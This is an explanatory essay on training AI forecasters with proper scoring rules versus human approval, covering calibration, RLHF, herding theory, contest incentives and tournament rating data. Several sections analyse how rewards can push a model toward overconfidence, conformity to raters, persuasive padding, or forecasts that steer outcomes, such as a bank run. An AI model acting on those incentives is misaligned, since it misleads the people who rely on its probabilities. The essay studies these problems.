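# Training AI forecasters on proper scoring rules versus human approval ratings

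## Two ways to grade a forecaster

A language model can forecast an event by reading a question and some news, writing out its reasoning, and ending with a probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) places this work within judgmental forecasting, where the typical question has a yes-or-no answer that nobody knows yet but that will later be known for certain. To improve such a model, developers need a way to grade its forecasts. They can wait for the outcome and score the probability against it with a formula called a proper scoring rule, or they can ask people right away how good the forecast looks. Either grade can serve as the reward in training, so a flaw in the grade tends to become a flaw in the model.

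### From question to outcome

One sample question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or termination of the 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The forecaster may use only information published by January 15. On January 9, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the US commerce secretary's account that a deal had stalled because the Indian prime minister never called Trump to close it (*India-US trade deal stalled after Modi did not call Trump*, 2026). On January 14, however, Bloomberg reported that the two countries' top diplomats were still discussing trade, with no date for a signing (*Rubio, India's Foreign Minister Hold Call as Trade Talks Drag On*, 2026).

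Reasonable forecasters could disagree here. Suppose one gives a 70% chance, writing that both governments keep talking and want a deal. Another gives 20%, writing that a cabinet member has just described the talks as stalled and that six weeks is a short time. The forecasts are invented, but the news is real. The written explanation accompanying each number is called the rationale.

On February 2 the two leaders announced an accord to cut the rate from 50% to 18%, as Bloomberg reported in *US-India Deal Eases Months of Tense Talks on Oil* (2026). Half of the 50% was a penalty for buying Russian oil, and the White House's order *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (2026) ended that penalty outright from February 7. So the question very probably resolved yes, which a dataset records as 1 (a no is 0). Some doubt remains because a strict reader could hold that a cut to 18%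 is neither a suspension nor a termination. Turtel and colleagues leave these decisions to a fixed resolver that uses later news and has no access to the forecast. They discard questions without a clear answer, and they do not print the label for this question.

A person rating the two rationales in mid-January would have had none of this information. The 20% rationale could easily have won, because a cabinet member's statement supported it. The outcome also doesn't prove that 20% was a bad estimate, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

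### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines a rule as proper if its expected value is best when the stated probability matches the true one. A forecaster trying to score well on average therefore has no reason to state a probability higher or lower than the one it believes.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, or (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. A 70% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of −0.36 if the event happens, and 0.49 and −1.20 if it does not. The tariff question resolved yes, so the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and a log score of −1.61. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score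 of 0.25 whatever happens, which is a useful baseline.

The rules differ most at the extremes. Someone who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The log score for the same mistake is −4.6, and it falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

We can learn little about a forecaster from one score. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, so about three in ten such events should not happen. In the table below, three imaginary forecasters answer the same ten questions.

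| Questions | Happened? | Measured | Bold | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | yes | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | no | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | yes | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| 7 to 10 | no | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Average log score (higher is better) | | −0.50 | −0.64 | −0.69 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUC (higher is better) | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

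Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The measured forecaster is calibrated, because four of the five events it put at 80% happened, as did one of the five it put at 20%. To compute the expected calibration error, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. The bold forecaster said 95% where 80% was right and 5% where 20% was right, so its gap is 0.15 in both bins. It is overconfident, meaning that it states probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence justifies.

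The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. The bold and measured forecasters rank the ten questions identically, so they have the same AUC. The bold one's overconfidence worsens only its calibration and its two scores.

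The calibration error measures the size of the gap between forecasts and outcomes, but not its direction. A forecaster that says 65% about events that happen 80% of the time also has a gap of 0.15, from being underconfident, so a rise in the error after training doesn't by itself show overconfidence. The error is also unstable in small samples. If question 4 had gone the other way, the measured forecaster's error would have jumped from 0 to 0.10. And a low error is easy to get. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of 965 questions resolved yes, so answering 28.5% every time would have given a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.20 without any insight into individual questions.

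### Training on approval

Approval here means a rater's judgment of a forecast or its explanation, made without knowing the outcome. Preference tuning trains a model on such judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors, showed them several answers to the same prompt, and recorded which they preferred.

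The researchers then trained a second model on those choices. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual formula linking the numbers to the choices. If answers *a* and *b* get rewards *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a rater prefers *a* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}}$$

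Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made, and the measure of fit is the logarithm of that probability, which is the log score. A reward model is therefore a forecaster of raters' choices, trained on a proper scoring rule. If most raters in January would have picked the 20% rationale on Indian tariffs, an ideal reward model would have given that rationale the higher reward.

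In the last step, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has read the answers being scored. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these scores as at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that training can over-optimize them. He also lists a bias toward longer answers as a known side effect.

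Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model directly on pairs of ranked answers, without a separate reward model, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The rankings don't have to come from people, so a paper's use of DPO doesn't show whether the feedback was human opinion. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses DPO as a baseline in a study of training on resolved questions.

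Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model is now only one of several training stages. Lambert describes current practice as a mix of imitating good answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An overconfident commercial chatbot is therefore weak evidence that training on human approval causes overconfidence. Comparing the same model before and after preference tuning provides better evidence.

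### Training on outcomes

Outcome training grades forecasts against resolved outcomes instead of using human ratings. Turtel and colleagues assembled 7,076 training questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, each with the information available before its cutoff. The model wrote eight separate answers to each question. A program extracted the final probability from each answer and scored it against the recorded outcome, and nobody graded the rationales. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, then made answers that scored above the average for their question more likely.

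Suppose the model gave four answers to the tariff question: 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the outcome is yes and the reward is the negative Brier score, they receive −0.64, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01. Training reinforces the 90% answer most, whatever reasoning led to it, even if 70% was the better reading of the January news. A similar question that resolved no would push the model toward lower answers. These pushes balance out near honest probabilities only over many questions, which is why researchers call outcome rewards noisy. Xu and colleagues add that such rewards give weak guidance on which step of a long search or argument deserved credit.

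Outcomes also arrive late. The questions in the 2026 study ran from 7 to 90 days. Training on past events with the answers hidden avoids the wait, but later news can leak into the evidence. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues had another language model flag test questions whose articles contained information from after the forecast date, and removed them.

Human raters can grade a forecast the same day, and they can judge anything on the page, including an invented source, a neglected base rate or a misread deadline. Scoring against the outcome comes weeks later and grades only the forecast probability, but it takes into account whether the event happened, which no rater knew.

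A third option, process feedback, rewards the quality of the research and reasoning, whatever the outcome. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster this way in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. A second language model, which did not see the outcome, scored each stretch of work on its search, use of evidence, inferences, probability estimates and record-keeping. Work containing a fabricated fact received a fixed penalty instead of a score. To argue against outcome rewards, they examined 150 research runs on 30 live questions and found that runs with process errors predicted the outcome about as often as runs without them. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, though the result is unsurprising because luck has a large effect in so small a sample. A rubric specifies what the grader should look for, which a general approval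 rating does not. But the grader still judges the text without knowing the answer, and can mistake a tidy rationale for a sound one.

### Three claims about approval

The suspicion that approval spoils forecasters contains three separate claims, and they can come apart.

The first claim is that tuning on approval makes a model overconfident, pushing its stated probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than the evidence warrants. The claim gains support if, on the same questions, events that the tuned model puts at 90% happen clearly less than 90% of the time and the shortfall is larger than before tuning. It loses support if the shortfall stays the same or shrinks, or if the tuned model is underconfident instead. A more assured tone in the rationale doesn't count as evidence unless the stated probability changes too.

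The persuasion claim is that approval may reward features of a rationale's text that persuade raters without making the forecast more accurate, such as length, fluency or a good story. Evidence for it would be raters or reward models scoring equally accurate forecasts higher when their rationales have these features, or a tuned model convincing people more often with no change in its Brier score. The claim would be weaker if higher ratings went with better forecasts even among rationales of similar length and style. A model could become more persuasive in this sense while also hedging every probability it gives.

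Conformity means moving toward a view that others already hold. To test whether a model conforms to a user's opinion, researchers can add an uninformative opinion to the prompt and measure whether the model's probability moves toward it, and whether it moves further after preference tuning. If the probability doesn't move, or moves no further after tuning, that would be evidence against the claim that preference tuning increases conformity. Movement toward market prices or crowd medians is harder to interpret, because following them is often wise. On 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, Turtel and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.151 for the market price and 0.190 for their best trained model, so moving toward the price would probably have helped that model. Following the price is a fault when the model discards correct information of its own to do so. Conformity can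 also counteract overconfidence, because a model that defers to a user who thinks the odds are about even will move toward 50%.

In most of the experiments relevant to these claims, people rated ordinary chat answers. In the InstructGPT data of Ouyang and colleagues, 45.6% of the prompts asked for generated text and 11.2% for brainstorming, and forecasting was not among the categories. Raters can look something up to check a factual answer, but nobody in January could look up a tariff decision made in February. Style may therefore have more room to sway ratings of forecasts, though this is an inference from ratings of chat answers.

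The largest body of ratings given to actual forecasts comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final season, in which participants rated the usefulness of other people's rationales on a five-point scale. The raters had already forecast the same questions, so they knew the subject. They saw the rationales but not the probabilities, so their ratings can show which kinds of argument they preferred, but not directly whether people prefer more extreme probabilities.

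## What each kind of reward asks for in theory

For any reward, simple algebra can show which report earns the most on average before a model is trained. A forecaster scored with a proper scoring rule does best by reporting its own belief. If the reward is human approval, the best report depends on what raters believe and like, and may not depend on the forecaster's evidence at all.

### Why proper scores favor honesty

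Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, so the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster's report affects only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what it believes. If it believes the probability is 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, and reporting 80% raises it to 0.28.

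The expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope as *p* changes is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is positive while *p* is below *q*, zero at *p* = *q* and negative above it. The expected score therefore peaks at the honest report. When honesty is the only best report, as it is for both rules, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper.

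Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. One example is the linear score, which is 1 minus the distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome (0 or 1). If the forecaster believes the event has probability *q*, the expected score is (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1). This is a straight line in *p*, so the best report is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it. A forecaster who believes 60%, for example, expects a score of 0.52 from reporting 60% and 0.60 from reporting 100%. Training on this score would therefore make a model overconfident even if no human rated its forecasts.

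Proper scores also reward research. Suppose a model has evidence for 60%, and one more article would move it to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. If the model forecasts honestly, reading the article improves its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15, the average of 0.09 at 90% and 0.21 at 30%. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train forecasters to search for their own evidence. They call the loss from missing evidence the information gap, and the further loss from misstating what the evidence supports the reporting gap. A model that skipped the article and then reported 80% would have an information gap of 0.09 and a reporting gap of 0.04. Ye and colleagues prove that maximizing a strictly proper score amounts to minimizing the expected sum of the two gaps, provided that no information about the outcome leaks into the evidence.

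These proofs show which report is best, but they don't guarantee that a trained model will give it. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on each of five strictly proper scoring rules, and the five resulting forecasters differed in calibration.

### A simple model of approval

Approval has no standard formula, so what follows is an illustrative model with invented numbers. A rater believes the event has probability *m*, dislikes forecasts far from *m*, and likes confidence with strength *c*. For reports above one half, let approval be

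$$A(p) = -(p-m)^2 + c\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The slope is −2(*p* − *m*) + *c*, which is zero at *p* = *m* + *c*/2. The best report is therefore *m* + *c*/2, capped at 100%, a formula that does not include the forecaster's own belief *q*.

Suppose the evidence supports 60%, the rater believes 70%, and *c* is 0.2. The table gives the expected reward for several reports.

| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Linear score (higher is better) | Approval (higher is better) |
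|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| 60% | 0.24 | −0.67 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.25 | −0.70 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.28 | −0.78 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −0.98 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −∞ | 0.60 | 0.01 |

A model trained to maximize this approval reports 80%. Its expected Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 it would get by reporting honestly or the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Half of the 20-point error comes from the rater's mistaken belief and half from the rater's preference for confidence. Either one alone would add 0.01 to the expected score, but together they add 0.04 because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error.

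For reports below one half, the natural counterpart is a bonus of *c*(½ − *p*), which pushes low forecasts lower. A model trained with both bonuses would never report anything between 40% and 60% when *c* is 0.2. Real raters' preferences probably don't change so abruptly at 50%, but researchers could look for a shortage of forecasts near even odds. Experiments are needed to determine whether *c* is positive for real raters at all.

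If there are several raters and none has a taste for confidence (*c* = 0), their average approval equals −(*p* − *m̄*)² minus the variance of their beliefs *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, where *m̄* is the mean belief. The model maximizes this approval by reporting *m̄*. If three raters believe 50%, 70% and 90%, the best report is 70%, even if the model's own evidence supports 60%. The reward therefore favors conformity to the raters' average opinion, although nobody intended it to. If each rater instead compares two forecasts and picks the one closer to their own belief, a forecast at the median belief wins a majority against any other.

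Persuasion enters the model when the rationale can change the rater's mind. Let it move the rater a fraction *a* of the way from *m* to the stated probability. The remaining disagreement is (1 − *a*)(*p* − *m*), and the best report becomes

$$p = m + \frac{c}{2(1-a)^2}$$

With *a* = 0.3 and the other numbers as before, the best report is about 90% instead of 80%. A persuasive rationale reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the rater, so the bonus for confidence moves the forecast further from the rater's initial view. If *c* is zero, the best report stays at *m* however persuasive the rationale is.

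### When approval does little harm

Approval from raters who know more than the model can train it well. Suppose the model from the earlier example has evidence for 60%, but the raters have read the article it missed. They believe 90% on half of such questions and 30% on the other half. The model can't tell these questions apart, so with *c* = 0 its best report is the average, 60%, which is also the honest forecast. The raters' beliefs vary less than yes-or-no outcomes do, so their approval would also be a less noisy training signal than single outcomes.

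The result depends on the raters being calibrated and having all the information the model has. If a document raises the model's probability for an event from 60% to 90%, but the raters have not seen it and stay at 60%, the model gets lower approval for reporting 90% than for reporting 60%. This is a problem if the goal is to train a forecaster that is better than its raters.

Mistakes can also cancel each other out. In the worked example, the 80% report was wrong because the evidence supported 60%. If the model had missed something and all the available evidence supported 80%, the same report would have been exactly right. Its expected Brier score would have been 0.16, compared with 0.20 for an honest report of 60%. Raters who are too timid but also reward boldness may produce good forecasts by accident.

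Raters might instead reward calibration directly. Suppose a rater knows that events with similar evidence happened with frequency *h*, and subtracts *k*(*p* − *h*)² from approval. The best report becomes (*m* + *c*/2 + *kh*)/(1 + *k*). With *h* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, the best report falls from 80% to 65%, and its expected Brier score is about 0.243, close to the score for an honest report. However, the rater gets *h* from resolved outcomes, so this method is partly training on outcomes.

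Calibration also doesn't require any insight into individual questions. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) recounts a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster with no knowledge of how events arise can achieve almost perfect calibration by randomizing its forecasts in the right way. Raters who reward only calibration would therefore discourage overconfidence in a model but do little to encourage research.

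### Experts judged by reputation

Economists have studied a related problem in people whose careers depend on how able they seem. Their models predict herding under some assumptions and exaggeration under others.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know. Two managers decide one after the other. Neither knows whether they are smart, with informative private signals, or dumb, with signals that are just noise. Both care only about how smart they appear to the labor market once the result is known.

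Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of paying off, and signals are right 70% of the time on average. The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels the first manager's good one and leaves the second manager's estimate at 60%. Managers look smarter when their decisions match the result, so the second manager invests too. Observers learn nothing from this second decision, because the manager would have invested with either signal.

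Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required smart managers to receive correlated signals, so that disagreement would itself look bad. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding also arises with independent signals, except in special cases such as an investment with exactly even odds, where conflicting signals would leave the second manager indifferent.

A forecaster can herd toward public information even without other forecasters to follow. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen study forecasters who combine public information with a private signal. The market compares the forecast with the eventual outcome to judge how precise the forecaster's private information is. Suppose public information points to 2% economic growth, a forecaster's signal points to 4%, and the two are equally precise. The honest forecast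 is 3%. A market that expects honesty would infer a signal of 4% from that forecast. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so expects a 4% signal to look a point too high. The forecaster therefore reports 2.5%, so that the market infers a signal of 3%.

A rational market would account for this shading. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in equilibrium, forecasts are less informative but not biased toward the public view. In one equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below the public expectation. A reward model is closer to the naive market. It scores forecasts the same way as the forecaster changes, until developers collect new ratings, so the incentive to shade can persist.

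If the market promises in advance to judge forecasters only by the size of their errors, honesty becomes optimal again in the same model. That promise is in effect a scoring rule. The distortion arises because the evaluator uses everything it knows to estimate the forecaster's talent.

People rate a forecast before the outcome is known, which strengthens the forecaster's incentive to match public opinion. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody ever observed the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always report the prior (the expectation everyone shares before seeing private information), because any departure would look like noise.

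The prediction reverses when forecasters know how good they are. Better information justifies larger departures from the public view, so a forecaster can signal talent by departing further than the evidence warrants. Ottaviani and Sørensen trace this result to a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole, in which the market also never sees the outcome. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu find a similar split among people who receive instructions. These people tend to comply because the instruction contains information, but may defy it to look capable when they alone know how accurate their own information is.

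*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) finds that workers whose supervisors evaluate them subjectively have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating a quantity whose true value nobody will ever learn, so the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own rougher estimate. This works if the boss's estimate is noisy but unbiased and the employee knows nothing about it, because estimating the truth is then the best way to get close. Once the employee can find out what the boss thinks, the employee puts effort into that instead. A boss with several employees can also reward agreement among them, which gives each a reason to find out what the others will say.

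On this account, the boss should hide any opinion until the employee has answered. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses of yes-men share their opinions first, and suggests that these bosses are judged on whether their subordinates agree with them. For a language model, a user's opinion in the prompt corresponds to the boss's opinion, so the remedy would be to keep raters' opinions out of the training prompts.

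| Model | Does the evaluator see the outcome? | Key assumption | Predicted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharfstein and Stein | yes | the expert sees an earlier decision and does not know their own ability | copies the earlier decision |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen, reputation | yes | the expert does not know their own ability, and the market expects honesty | too close to the public view |
| Prendergast | no | the expert can learn the evaluator's opinion | too close to the evaluator |
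| Prendergast and Stole | no | the expert knows their own ability | too far from the public view |
| Error score fixed in advance | yes | the evaluator keeps to the score | honest |

Studies of human forecasters do not establish which pressure is stronger. Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies in which financial analysts gave too much weight to their private information, and one study of stock recommendations whose results are consistent with herding. Language models also have no careers to protect, so the theories apply to them only to the extent that raters grade a forecast by how knowledgeable its author seems. In that case, training favors whatever creates that impression.

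### Prizes for rank

A proper score favors honesty only if the forecaster's reward is proportional to the score. Contests usually reward whoever scores best, which can favor exaggeration. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting anything above 90%, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Reporting 95% therefore quadruples their expected chance of winning the prize, while worsening their expected Brier score by only 0.0225.

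People do play this way. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a Kaggle machine learning competition on the US college basketball tournament. He described modeling his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Adding contestants does not remove the incentive to misreport. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyze a contest with a very large number of forecasters in which the closest forecast wins. A forecaster gains by being right when few others are, so everyone gives too much weight to their private signal. In the growth example, the equilibrium forecast is about 3.24%, compared with 3% for an honest forecaster and 2.5% for one trying to impress a naive market. Marinovic and colleagues combine the contest and reputation motives and find that forecasters report honestly only when the two exactly cancel. Asking more questions can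 help. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that misreporting persists in larger contests, but also identifies conditions under which forecasters stay close to the truth.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best in every case. A contest has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report will do just as well. They propose picking the winner by lottery instead. With two forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is one half plus half the amount by which their score exceeds their rival's, where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the event is 80% likely and faces a rival who reports 90% expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest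 and 49.4% by reporting 95%. The better forecaster has only a slight advantage in a single lottery. If there are many independent events, holding a lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most makes it nearly certain that the best forecaster is picked.

Turtel and colleagues compare a model's answers with their group's average during training, which does not create a winner-take-all contest. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged, although dividing by the spread of the scores, a common further step, can shift the target. A laboratory can still create such a contest outside the training algorithm if it trains many forecasters and releases whichever tops a short leaderboard, because extreme forecasts may win by luck.

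### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proofs above hold *q* fixed while the forecaster chooses *p*. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts do not affect what they predict, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in a 1956 paper. This assumption fails when people act on a forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI predicting whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

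Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event after the forecaster has published *p*. An honest forecast is now a fixed point, a report for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. The expected Brier score is

$$(p-f(p))^2 + f(p)(1-f(p))$$

A forecaster can lower the second term by making the event more certain, even if the forecast becomes less accurate. Suppose a forecast of 60% would give the event a 60% chance, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.3 points. The best report is then 67.5%, which gives the event about a 62% chance. If each extra point raises the chance by 0.5 points instead, the best report is 100%. The event then happens 80% of the time, and the expected Brier score is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the honest 60%. In this example, a strictly proper rule rewards overconfidence even though no human rates the forecast.

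Such a forecaster could be honest and still cause harm. One version of the bank example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The 10% and 90% forecasts score equally well, so the forecaster has no incentive to choose the one that lets the bank survive over the one that ruins it.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper rule there are cases in which the best report is not a fixed point, and that under fairly mild assumptions it almost never is. For yes-or-no questions with limited influence, a suitable rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes. But the stakes then have to vary enormously across the probability scale, so a model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well for probabilities near two thirds and badly for those near one half. With three or more outcomes, no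 proper rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, but constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it in a model that includes audits.

Another remedy is to change the training procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues consider methods that hold the event's probability fixed while improving the forecast, then update the probability and repeat. Under suitable conditions these methods settle on a fixed point, though the starting point may determine which one. Training on past questions is a simpler way to avoid the problem, because a new forecast cannot change an event that has already happened. If developers train on live forecasts that people act on, the incentive to influence events depends largely on how they assign the reward. Scoring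 several answers to a question against the same recorded outcome gives none of them special credit for influencing it.

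## What people reward when they rate forecasts

The approval model in the previous section did not give a value for *c*, which measures how strongly raters favor confidence. Ratings of real forecasts show which kinds of rationale people value and whether those rationales come with accurate forecasts. But the raters in the geopolitical tournament never saw the probabilities, so evidence about confidence must come mainly from experiments in which advisers state how sure they are.

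### Tournament ratings and accuracy

Raters in the tournament judged a rationale's usefulness using a checklist from the training course, which included comparing the question with similar past cases, adjusting to new evidence, and identifying the key players and their incentives. Rationales that applied the checklist very well earned the top rating. Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 58,104 of these ratings, an average of about 11 for each of 5,190 rationales on 87 yes-or-no questions.

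A forecast's accuracy score was the local crowd's Brier score minus the forecast's own, where the local crowd's forecast was the median of the 11 preceding forecasts on the question. A positive score means the forecast beat the crowd. Average ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with this score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o score every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each of 60 markers of good and bad reasoning, such as use of statistics, confirmation bias and extreme confidence. They used regression on the first three seasons to find the weights that best predicted accuracy, then applied those weights to the rated rationales from the fourth. The resulting composite score correlated with accuracy at 0.23.

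The gap between 0.23 and 0.07 overstates the raters' failure. GPT-4o saw both the probability and the rationale, while the raters saw only the rationale. In the main analysis of the whole tournament, the marker with the largest positive weight was whether the rationale matched the forecast, which nobody can judge without seeing the probability. The regression was also fitted to past outcomes, while the raters followed a checklist.

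Luck also keeps any such correlation low. In a separate analysis of forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons, accuracy in one season correlated with the accuracy of individual forecasts in the next at only 0.13 on average. By that standard, the ratings carried a little information.

The ratings were informative mostly about the worst rationales. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by average rating. The lowest-rated group had Brier scores 0.10 worse than the local crowd's, and the third-lowest group 0.05 worse. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the lowest- and highest-rated of the middle three groups, or between the lowest- and highest-rated of the top three. A developer could therefore use such ratings to filter out poor rationales, but they would do little to help turn a good forecaster into an excellent one.

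### What raters noticed

The ratings were much easier to predict than the outcomes. A regression on the reasoning markers and the length of the rationale produced scores that had a correlation of 0.74 with average ratings. Rationales made up mostly of verifiable facts got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), as did longer ones (0.62 for the square root of the word count). The square root gives each extra word less weight as the text grows, so going from 25 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 225. Length had almost no correlation with forecast accuracy (−0.03).

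The researchers ran one regression predicting ratings and another predicting accuracy, with the same features in both. Length had the largest weight of any feature in the ratings regression and a small negative weight in the accuracy regression. GPT-4o marked rationales as extremely confident if they declared that an event "will" or "will not" happen, or called the outcome nearly certain. This marker had almost no weight in the ratings regression, but it had the largest weight in the accuracy regression, and that weight was negative.

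The exact weight on extreme confidence may be unreliable. Another marker, for language that treats an outcome as inevitable or impossible, has nearly the same definition but predicted better accuracy in the main analysis. A regression can give two overlapping markers large weights of opposite sign. But extreme confidence also went with worse accuracy when the researchers analyzed it alone across the full tournament, so the negative sign is probably right.

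Raters were broadly right about which features are good. They gave higher ratings to concrete reasoning and attention to deadlines, which were associated with better forecasts, and lower ratings to gut feeling, oversimplification and vague generalities, which were associated with worse ones. Across all the features, correlations with ratings agreed moderately well with correlations with accuracy, at 0.45. But raters misjudged how much each feature matters. When the researchers compared regression weights instead, the agreement fell to 0.06.

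Individual raters also disagreed with each other. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average correlation between two raters was 0.33. But this disagreement explains little of the weak link between ratings and accuracy, because averaging the ratings removes much of the noise. With 11 raters per rationale, the average rating has a reliability of about 0.84 by the standard formula. The ratings therefore measured the raters' shared taste fairly well, and that taste had little to do with which forecasts turned out well. Hiring more raters would mostly measure the same taste more precisely.

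People mistake length for quality outside forecasting too. In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson had 8,693 adults play a game after reading advice from earlier players. The best players had written more advice than the others, but their advice helped no more. Participants still believed it had helped them more, even though they weren't told how well their advisers had played.

### Rating a forecaster over many questions

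Ratings track accuracy better when averaged over a forecaster's whole season, because much of the luck cancels out. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales each, average ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.40. The composite reached 0.50, but with so few forecasters the difference was not statistically significant. When Karvetski and colleagues lowered the minimum to five rationales, raising the sample to 242 forecasters, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.48, and the difference was significant.

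The length of the rationales may explain part of the raters' success here. Across the full tournament, forecasters who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because diligent people both research more and write more. A rater who favors long rationales would then unintentionally favor diligent forecasters. This helps when choosing between people, but much less in training, where the answers being compared usually come from the same model, which can write more without doing more research.

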